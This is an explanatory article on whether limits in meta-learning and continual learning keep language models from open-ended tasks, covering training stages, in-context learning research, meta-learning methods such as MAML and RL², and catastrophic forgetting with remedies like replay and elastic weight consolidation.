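# Whether meta-learning and continual learning are hard enough to keep AI systems from generalising to open-ended tasks

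## How language models are trained, and the argument that they cannot learn enough

Meta-learning and continual learning are two areas of machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities and the ability to learn more. Both matter to a dispute about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. These models write software, answer examination questions and work for hours on assigned projects, but some researchers argue that their training leaves out something most human work depends on, and that the most consequential forms of AI are therefore further off than they look. That argument depends on what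 the training does and what a model can still change afterwards.

### Weights, layers and gradient descent

A language model is a very large mathematical formula. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). The formula's adjustable numbers are called weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026 that anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

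The formula first turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3). These lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token, mixing in numbers from the tokens before it. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token counts, so that in "the river burst its bank" the list for "bank" comes to include information from "river". After the last layer, a final step turns the latest token's list into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

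Training starts from random weights, and so from useless predictions. Each step runs a forward pass on real text, where the next token is already there to compare with, and computes a loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a text x₁, x₂, … and weights θ, the total is

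L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

Calculus then gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The collection of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L(θ). Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a very large number of times. Because each weight takes part in predictions on all sorts of subjects, a step that improves one prediction can spoil another, which matters a good deal once somebody wants to teach a finished model something new.

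### The standard recipe

Few companies publish how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has done so for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data and cost for each stage of training. The models are small by current standards, but they were trained in the usual stages.

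Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 learns to predict the next token in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, program code and other text. Two shorter rounds with the same loss follow. One uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The other uses long documents to raise the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for all training after these rounds at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining corpus.

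A pretrained model only continues the text it receives. To make it answer questions, the developers next train it to imitate examples of requests with good responses. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model had about 2.25 million of these examples, well over half of them in mathematics and code. Other language models wrote most of the responses, and the developers filtered out wrong or incomplete ones. In a test on a smaller version, further training to imitate responses from a strong outside model lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. The same responses were useful when the developers paired each with a worse one and trained the model to prefer the better one. They used 200,000 such pairs.

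The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores them, for instance by checking a mathematical answer against the known one or running tests on code. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. Olmo 3's training weights each attempt by its score minus the average score of its group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the training software looks for other problems. The method therefore works only on tasks that can be scored and that the model already completes some of the time.

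Olmo 3's training set for this stage had about 105,000 problems. Around a fifth were general conversation, where another language model graded the responses. It is an open question how far the method extends beyond mathematics and code. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), a paper on automatic grading, describes existing scoring methods as effective in those two fields but struggling in more open-ended ones, and proposes a remedy. A year later, the developers of Kimi K3 applied reinforcement learning to code, general tasks and tasks that require using tools.

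The larger Olmo 3 model's score on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition rose with each stage, from 66.2% after imitation to 70.7% after the paired responses and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Three further weeks of reinforcement learning raised it to 78.1%. The main run, without those three weeks, lasted about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including 47 days for pretraining and its two follow-up rounds. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, based on market prices.

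After the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains. A developer can train a new version without retraining on all the old data together with the new, although the article suggests otherwise. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers took the released weights of an earlier Kimi model, continued pretraining on a corpus made up mostly of code, and then added reinforcement learning. But no ordinary product updates its weights from one working day to the next.

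### What a released model can still vary

*Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that a model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input. This still allows more adaptation than it may seem to.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical size, while Kimi K3 has a window of a million. Any text in the window can change the model's behaviour, and models often do a task better after seeing a few worked examples there, which is called in-context learning. Text that drops out of the window no longer influences the model directly. This differs from forgetting in the weights because the model could use the text again if somebody put it back.

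The software also stores internal results computed from the text in the window. For every token, each layer produces two lists of numbers that attention will need later. Later tokens cannot change these lists, so the software keeps them instead of recomputing them for each new token. Kimi K3 costs $3.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.30 per million tokens of input whose results are already stored (Kimi, 2026). The store grows with every token, so something inside a running model does change as it works. But the text and the weights together determine everything in the store, so it is not an independent memory.

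The model adds to its own context window when it reasons in writing before answering. This reasoning becomes input for everything that follows, and on a long task it can contain much of what the model has worked out so far. Kimi K3's developers warn that its output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't include its earlier reasoning in the input.

That surrounding software, the harness, runs the model's actions and can save notes, memories and reusable procedures to disk between sessions. Without these, an agent (a model that acts through tools) that solves a difficult request today has to work it out again if the same request comes back tomorrow. *Learning on the Job* (2026) addresses this by turning each episode into written rules that the agent can look up. *Context Language Models* (2026) gives the model even more control by treating its whole context as a file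 it can edit freely. According to Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, who write about how to evaluate systems that keep learning, memory features and in-context learning are widely used, while changing the weights after release is still a research topic.

### Open-ended tasks

An open-ended task has goals, methods and required knowledge that are not fixed in advance, so whoever does it has to find some of them out along the way. A task's length and difficulty don't determine whether it is open-ended. For example, a competition problem can be very hard even when it is clear exactly what would count as a solution.

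One of Kimi K3's demonstrations was an almost fully specified job. The model had to reproduce a set of known relations between physical properties of neutron stars. The target and methods were both in the literature, so an outsider could have written down beforehand what success would look like. The model worked through more than 20 papers, tested over 300 candidate descriptions of dense matter and wrote more than 3,000 lines of code. It finished in about two hours; Kimi estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. The model still had a little to discover, since it came across inconsistencies in the published formulas.

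Suppose a company employs a model as a software engineer on one of its teams for a year. Nobody can write full instructions for the job. The team rejects some changes for reasons nobody has written down, a large customer's complaint in the spring changes what counts as finished, and by summer the product depends on tools that did not exist when the model was trained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant with similar problems. Its weights date from January, so it doesn't know about software libraries released in March. It also cannot learn the team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. This assistant has poor notes, and a harness that saved the correction and placed it in the context next time might well prevent the repeated mistake. It is much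 less obvious whether notes could also replace a year's growth in judgement, and much of the dispute is about whether they could.

### The argument

Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Open-ended tasks require learning during the task.
2. The present recipe gives models neither a general ability to learn nor lasting learning after release.
3. Closing that gap is hard and will take long.

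Therefore transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, is further off than benchmark scores suggest.

The argument's best-known proponent is the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In a June 2025 essay about today's models as substitutes for employees, he complained that users are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box" (Patel, 2025). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a version that applies to systems trained by imitation.

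The claim about the training recipe combines two complaints, either of which could be true without the other. A model might learn quickly within one session but retain nothing afterwards, or it might store every new fact permanently but still be slow to master an unfamiliar kind of work. Companies now buy practice environments for single skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and proponents see this as a sign that models lack a general ability to learn. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) contrasts this practice with how people learn, since they don't need to rehearse with every program they may one day use.

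A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method, and the model normally attempts each task without preparation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks do not measure whether a model becomes more competent as conditions change. If open-ended work depends on that ability, a model could keep achieving record scores without getting much closer to doing the engineer's job. This argument for a delay needs all three of its premises, so refuting any one would defeat it, but not any other reasons for expecting a delay.

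Those who deny that open-ended tasks require learning along the way must hold that a model can start with enough knowledge and skill to do them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view. Transformer quotes him as saying that models stuck at roughly current levels, without continual learning, would still transform the world. Patel takes the opposite view in a summary reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He attributes the slow uptake of AI in large companies to abilities the models lack, not to stodgy management.

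Those who reject the premise about the training recipe hold that training already produces a system that can learn, or soon will with more of the same, and that the system learns through its context and notes instead of changes to its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* outlines how this might work, using long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation, and presents part of the scheme as untested. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

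Some people accept that language models are missing something but expect researchers to supply it soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* suggests that the path could be shorter than most people assume if techniques for learning in the weights scale. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, is far less hopeful. In his view, a system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experience, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb the result without overwriting what it had already learned, and nobody had yet shown a system that could do this.

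## Meta-learning: what it is to learn how to learn

The complaint that training gives language models no general ability to learn is about meta-learning. In ordinary training, each example is a single item, such as a labelled photograph, while in meta-learning each example is a whole task with a little data of its own. A system might get five photographs of Segways, have to pick out the Segways among some new photographs, and then move on to another kind of object. Training adjusts the system according to how well it does on the new photographs, so over many such tasks it gets better at learning from just five.

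### The outer loop and the inner loop

The formal definition starts from a distribution over tasks, p(T), from which training draws tasks at random. Each task T comes with learning data D_T and a loss L_T, measured on other data from the same task. The inner loop is a procedure A that takes the system's weights θ and the learning data, and produces a system adapted to that task. The outer loop looks for the weights that make the adapted system as good as possible on average:

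θ* = arg min_θ E_{T∼p(T)} [ L_T( A(θ, D_T) ) ].

E stands for the average over tasks. The loss inside it is measured after adaptation, which distinguishes meta-learning from training one model on many tasks at once. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the inner loop counts as learning only if its predictions improve as D_T grows. By this standard, a model that does a task well immediately, but no better after a hundred examples, has learned nothing during the task.

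### A starting point for gradient descent

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept gradient descent as the inner loop and learned only the weights it starts from. Their method, MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from p(T).
2. For each task, compute the gradient on a few examples and take a step from the shared starting weights: θ′_T = θ − α ∇L_T(θ).
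3. Measure the loss of θ′_T on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Move the starting weights so that those losses fall: θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_T L_T(θ′_T).

Suppose a model has a single weight and a task has the loss (θ − 4)². From θ = 0 the loss is 16. With a step size of α = 0.25, the inner step moves the weight to 2, and the loss falls to 4. If the model had started from θ = 1, the same step would have taken it to 2.5, with a loss of 2.25. The outer loop adjusts the starting weight to reduce the loss after the inner step, not the loss before it. This requires differentiating through the inner step, which adds computation to training. A little further training, or fine-tuning, then adapts the resulting model to a new task, and it set records on two image-recognition benchmarks of the time. But somebody still has to change its weights for every new task, which the makers of today's assistants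 don't do.

### A network whose activity does the learning

The inner loop can also run without changing the weights. A recurrent network reads one input at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from step to step. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained such a network to learn through changes in its hidden state.

During training, the network plays several episodes in a randomly chosen environment. At every step it receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new environment begins. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes in one environment. No fixed behaviour does well in every environment, so the weights come to encode a procedure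 for finding out what works in the current one. Nobody has to program the exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it follows from the objective, because exploring early raises the reward in later episodes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) also presented this idea.

Duan and colleagues tested the network on rows of slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, random play earned 49.9 on average, the trained network earned 83.5, and the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for this problem, earned 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The researchers then trained the same network to imitate recorded games of the Gittins strategy, and it caught up. So the network could carry out the better procedure, but the reinforcement learning in the outer loop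 had failed to find it.

### In-context learning

Language models learn in context although nobody set up a distribution of tasks for them. The first lines of a French–English word list help predict the later lines, so a model that uses them gets a lower pretraining loss. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes pretraining as an outer loop and the learning that takes place in the forward pass as an inner loop. It calls the inner loop "in-context learning" and the two loops together "meta-learning".

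GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, with only an instruction, 84.0 with one worked example and 85.0 with several. Most of the skill was there before the first example, which is a reason to be cautious about calling the improvement learning. However, across 42 benchmarks, scores rose faster with model size when the models were given examples than when they weren't.

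Researchers understand the simplest mechanism well. Language models are transformers, networks in which each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Suppose the text contains "chat: cat" among other pairs and ends with "chat:". A head in an early layer adds information about "chat" to the list of numbers for "cat". A head in a later layer uses that information to find the position that matches the final "chat", and copies "cat" from it. This pair of heads is called an induction head. The association between "chat" and "cat" exists only in the internal results that the software stores for the current text. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) found an induction head in a transformer with only two layers. They also found that people solving the same puzzle moved a computer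 mouse first to the matching item and then to its label.

### Fitting a line from examples

Copying cannot produce an answer that appears nowhere in the context, and transformers can do that too. Take the prompt 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, where each number in an odd place is an input and the number after it is the output. The rule is "multiply by 3", so the next number should be 12. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer on a harder version. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. Every prompt uses new random weights w, which the model never sees. (These are part of the problem, not the network's own weights.)

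Least squares, the standard method for such problems, predicts perfectly after 20 examples because they give 20 equations in 20 unknowns. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero.

The model must have been working out the weights from the examples rather than recalling memorised answers. Its training included 32 million weight lists, and Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among them would still give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 different weight lists. The best match would then give an error of about 0.5, but the model did about as well as before.

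It is less clear how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compared the errors of trained transformers with those of known algorithms. The similarity was 0.991 for Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and 0.957 for gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that language models carry out something like gradient descent on the examples during the forward pass, and found that a model fine-tuned on those examples behaved similarly. Similar outputs do not prove that the internal steps are the same.

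### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Another account describes what a model infers but not how. According to Xie and colleagues, pretraining gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each task it might be facing. The examples in the context rule some tasks out and make others more likely, and the model averages its predictions across tasks, weighted by the updated probabilities. On this reading, the model retrieves tasks it already knows.

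Whether that amounts to learning depends on the prior. Suppose the rule is "multiply by 3", and a model considers only two rules possible, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", each with probability ½. It weights each rule w by exp(−Σ(y − wx)²/2σ²), where σ² is the amount of noise it expects in the data. Another model considers every multiplier possible, with a bell-shaped prior around zero. Its best estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²), a method called ridge regression. With σ² = 1 and the same example (input 1, output 3) over and over, the estimates are:

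| Examples seen | Model that knows only 2 and 5 | Model that allows any multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.97 |

Both models are perfectly Bayesian. The model with two rules is closer at first, but more evidence only raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's prior can shift within a context. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 a series of regression tasks in one prompt. GPT-3 did better on the last task than on the first, apparently because its prior had shifted towards the kind of task in the prompt.

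### How many training tasks it takes

Kirsch and colleagues studied when a transformer becomes a general learner. They generated tasks from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For each task they chose a random way to scramble the pixels and reassigned the ten labels, so the model had to work out from examples which scrambled image went with which label. With few training tasks, the model memorised them, and examples in the context made no difference. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, and it improved only on those tasks. It improved on new tasks only when it was large enough and was trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

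The resulting learner also worked on other kinds of images. Trained only on scrambled digits, it classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, against 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On small colour photographs it scored only 19%, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy rose to about 45% when the researchers fed in features from a network already trained on photographs. In these tests, general learning was possible without much prior knowledge, but slow.

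In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested the two models in the table. They used noisy weighted sums of eight numbers, with up to 16 examples per prompt, and drew the training tasks from a fixed list of between a handful and about a million tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian model that considers only the tasks on the list. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, which can learn any task of this form.

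When the researchers trained longer on the same lists, models with short lists became more closely tied to their training tasks. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, longer training instead brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though sticking to the list would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the input length doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. That is encouraging, since the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with input length. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved that a small number of tasks is enough for a simplified one-layer model.

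In these regression experiments the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained a transformer on one region of the task space and tested it on the rest. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformer failed outside its region, but above 120° it did about equally well everywhere, even on directions almost opposite to the centre of the region. A Bayesian model with the training region as its prior could never do this. The result is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because directions within 120° make up about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions.

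The specialised models beat least squares within their own region when there were few examples, because they could rule out most answers in advance. A company that trains a model for a known line of work may well prefer a specialised one.

Later work has extended these results, but only to tasks that are still close to simple mathematical ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same threshold when the training tasks have internal structure, regardless of the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proved that a model trained on diverse tasks can generalise to regions with zero probability in training, and found matching behaviour in GPT-2, an early language-model design. But the review *The Illusion of Replacement* (August 2026) still describes the evidence as covering narrower settings than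 in-context learning in general. No theory yet gives the number of tasks a model would need in order to learn, say, an unfamiliar profession.

### Which data produce in-context learning

Other properties of the data matter besides the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment in which Chan and colleagues showed that in-context learning appeared in a small model only when the data were bursty and contained many rare classes. In bursty data, an item appears several times close together and then hardly at all, as a character's name does in a novel. A rare item is hard for a model to learn in its weights, but the model can learn about it from its recent appearances in the context.

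The training data also affect how a model generalises. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that small transformers used general rules when generalising from information stored in their weights, but relied on similarity to individual examples when generalising from information in the context. Pretraining on sequences that required rules removed the difference.

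Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compared transformers with 530 people. Each trial showed a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with another copy of one of the pictures in the middle. The right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from that picture in the ring. A learner could discover this rule or memorise the digit for each picture. When all pictures appeared equally often, people scored 85.7% on new pictures, where only the rule helps, and transformers scored almost 100%. When a few pictures dominated training, people's score on new pictures fell to 17.0% and the transformers' to about chance, though both remembered the digits for the familiar pictures almost perfectly. People and transformers switched from using the rule to memorising at about the same degree of repetition. When training mixed repeated and varied pictures, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people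 learned to do both.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures first were better at the rule than people who saw the repeated ones first, and they memorised just as well. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of the training and lost it during the second half. If large models behaved the same way, updating a model's weights on a narrow, repetitive job could damage its ability to learn in context. However, the transformers in this experiment were tiny, and the researchers warn that scale and pretraining may change the result.

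### An agent trained on billions of games

The recurrent learners of 2016 did well on simple problems, but *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) still listed complex tasks as future research. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's attempt at them. Its agent, AdA, moves through a simulated 3D world, which it sees in first person. Objects react according to rules that differ from game to game. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

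DeepMind generated a pool of 25 billion games and trained AdA mostly on those at the edge of its current ability. Its weights stayed fixed during testing. AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new games from the same generator. It also improved about as fast as human players on 30 games the researchers had designed by hand. AdA usually tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then carried it out more efficiently.

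The number of games mattered here too. A pool of 25 billion gave better results than a pool of 200 million for models of the same size, and the difference was bigger for the larger model. Training this way is slow; according to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), one run took five weeks.

AdA failed at one hand-designed game that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training, and a learner whose generality comes from the spread of its training tasks would be expected to fail at them. The space of games is also open-ended only in being enormous. AdA receives the goal of every game in coded form, whereas open-ended work often includes working out what the goal should be.

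### A general learner or a store of skills

Garg and colleagues ask whether language models learn new tasks or are "simply indexing into a vast set of known tasks". A model that is indexing has a large store of skills and can tell from the context which to use. A general learner can use its experience in a task to build a skill it did not already have.

Improvement over the first few examples does not distinguish a system that has learned how to learn from one that selects from a store of skills, because the examples also show which stored skill to select. The models that Kirsch and colleagues trained on an intermediate number of tasks improved in this way but failed on anything new. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield ran trials in which the context contradicted what the learner had memorised. A model that follows the context in such a trial is using it, but might still be applying a familiar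 rule.

We can distinguish a general learner from a store of skills by measuring how performance changes with experience on a task that no stored skill fits. A store of skills stops improving once it has found its nearest skill, like the model in the table that stays at 2, whereas a general learner keeps improving until it does about as well as the best known method. Raventós and colleagues ran this test on tasks halfway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better than a model limited to those 32 tasks, while one trained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge regression.

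Doing the same with a commercial language model is much harder, because nobody can list the tasks in trillions of tokens of text. A task that seems new may have been on a web page in its training data. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) gives this as one reason for studying models trained on small, known datasets. The alternative is to invent tasks, as the makers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark do with interactive games, and to record how the system improves throughout as well as its final score.

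Even then, *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a problem can be new to the inner loop when the outer loop has trained on many of the same kind. Every learner in these experiments is general within some family of tasks, such as weighted sums, scrambled images or games with coloured objects. This is enough to refute the strongest version of the complaint about training, that a network with fixed weights can only select from what it knows. But the family of tasks that pretraining and reinforcement learning cover may still not include the kind of learning that a year in a job requires. Pretraining text contains far more than 32,768 tasks, but real tasks also vary in far more ways than a weighted sum of 32 numbers, and the experiments don't show how many more tasks that extra variation would require.

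They are also short. The regression models learned from a few dozen examples at most, and AdA from 13 attempts. Kirsch and colleagues note that conventional learning algorithms often process millions of inputs, and that this was still difficult for an inner loop of this kind. When they compared several network designs, the amount of memory available during the task was a much better predictor of how well a design learned than its number of weights. For a language model, the context window limits this memory.

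## Continual learning: five abilities that go by one name

What a language model learns from its context window lasts only as long as the text stays there. Continual learning is about improvement that lasts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark made of professional assignments that build on one another, defines it with an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θₙ stands for the system's weights after n updates and sₙ for everything it stores outside them, such as notes and reusable procedures. The experience eₙ may include worked examples, records of the system's own actions and feedback on them. The procedure Uₙ uses all three to produce new weights, new stored state, or both. When the weights are fixed, only s changes. The aim in every case is to improve later work while preserving useful old abilities. By this definition, a model that keeps useful notes can be a continual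 learner, as can one that its developer retrains every night.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, uses the term more narrowly. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the interviewer objected that AI assistants do form memories of their users. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." The disagreement is partly about a word and is easier to judge once we separate the abilities people expect from continual learning.

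### Five abilities

There are at least five, and a system can have any one of them without the rest. The clearest cases are very simple machines.

Recalling new facts requires only storage. A searchable archive of a company's meeting notes can return a decision years after it was made, but adding more notes doesn't make the archive better at any task. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, many memory tests for language models measure only this kind of recall, using questions about past conversations, and don't measure whether the model's later work improves.

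Keeping old skills is difficult only when new learning changes the parts that those skills depend on. It is trivial for a machine that never changes. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies as well as it did when it left the factory, but it has none of the other four abilities.

A system stays able to learn if it learns its two-thousandth task as well as its first. Erasing the system before every task guarantees this. In the plasticity experiments described below, the researchers did this to one network, which had a single layer of weights, by resetting the weights to zero before each task. The network kept nothing from earlier tasks and formed no concepts, since it classified pictures directly from their pixels, but it never got worse at learning.

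Improving with practice means doing later work better because of earlier work. A program that plays ten slot machines, keeps the average payout of each, and mostly plays the one with the highest average will earn more per pull as the evening goes on. But it can't report what any particular pull paid, and it can't learn another game. If somebody swaps the machines, thousands of old payouts outweigh the new ones, so it adapts very slowly, and by the time it has adapted, it has lost what it learned about the old machines.

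Forming new concepts is the hardest ability to find on its own. A program that groups a shop's customers by their purchases may find types of customer that nobody had defined. If it runs once and stops, it has none of the other abilities. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, gives the human example of elite athletes, who often have private names for very specific things they do, and sometimes no name at all.

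A software engineer could need all five abilities within a year. An AI system doing the job can store the customer's complaint in notes, and fixed weights preserve its old coding skills. The dispute is mostly about the other three: learning new tools, getting better at predicting which changes the team will reject, and noticing that a dozen seemingly unrelated bugs are cases of one problem that has no name yet.

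### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. A model with two weights is enough to show it. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and its loss is the squared error. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is −1.

Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent on A raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1). The prediction is then 2, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0. Training then continues on B alone. Only w₁ affects the prediction for B, so gradient descent moves w₁ from 1 to −1 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets B exactly right, but on A it predicts −1 + 1 = 0, as it did before any training, and its loss on A is back at 4.

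The model had enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights (−1, 3) solve A and B together. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) note in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* that real networks that forget when they learn two tasks in sequence can also typically do both if trained on them together. Some forgetting is unavoidable when a network has to remember more than it can hold, but the usual cause is the learning algorithm, which takes no account of earlier tasks.

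Changing a network's weights freely helps it learn a new task but makes it forget earlier ones, and limiting those changes to prevent forgetting makes the new task harder to learn. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) quantifies the trade-off as a function of how long tasks last, and evaluates a learner by its error during learning instead of by how much it has forgotten afterwards.

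### Replay, penalties and added modules

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. If the two-weight model alternates between fitting B and fitting A, its prediction for A after successive rounds on B is 0, then 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the right answer of 2. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that replay has a counterpart in theories of human memory, in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex then learns it gradually, interleaved with others. For machines, the difficulty was that more numerous and complex tasks need a larger store of old examples.

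A penalty avoids storing the examples by protecting the weights that mattered for them. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, the loss while learning B is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

θ*_A stands for the weights at the end of training on A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions on A depend on weight i. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight. In the example, both weights have an F of 1 if we assume noise with a variance of 1, so the loss becomes

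(w₁ + 1)² + (λ/2) [(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²].

Different values of λ then give these results:

| Method | Weights after B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 18 | (0.8, 1) | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Replay, after many rounds | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Changing λ improves performance on one task only by reducing it on the other. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it penalises a fall in w₁ even when a rise in w₂ could make up for it.

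A network with millions of weights has more freedom to adjust, but the penalty still does badly on a standard test. Split-MNIST presents handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In the harder version, the network must then tell all ten digits apart. Irie and colleagues list 19.8% accuracy for elastic weight consolidation and 19.5% for plain gradient descent, roughly what a network would get by recognising only the last pair. Training on all the digits together gives nearly 100%.

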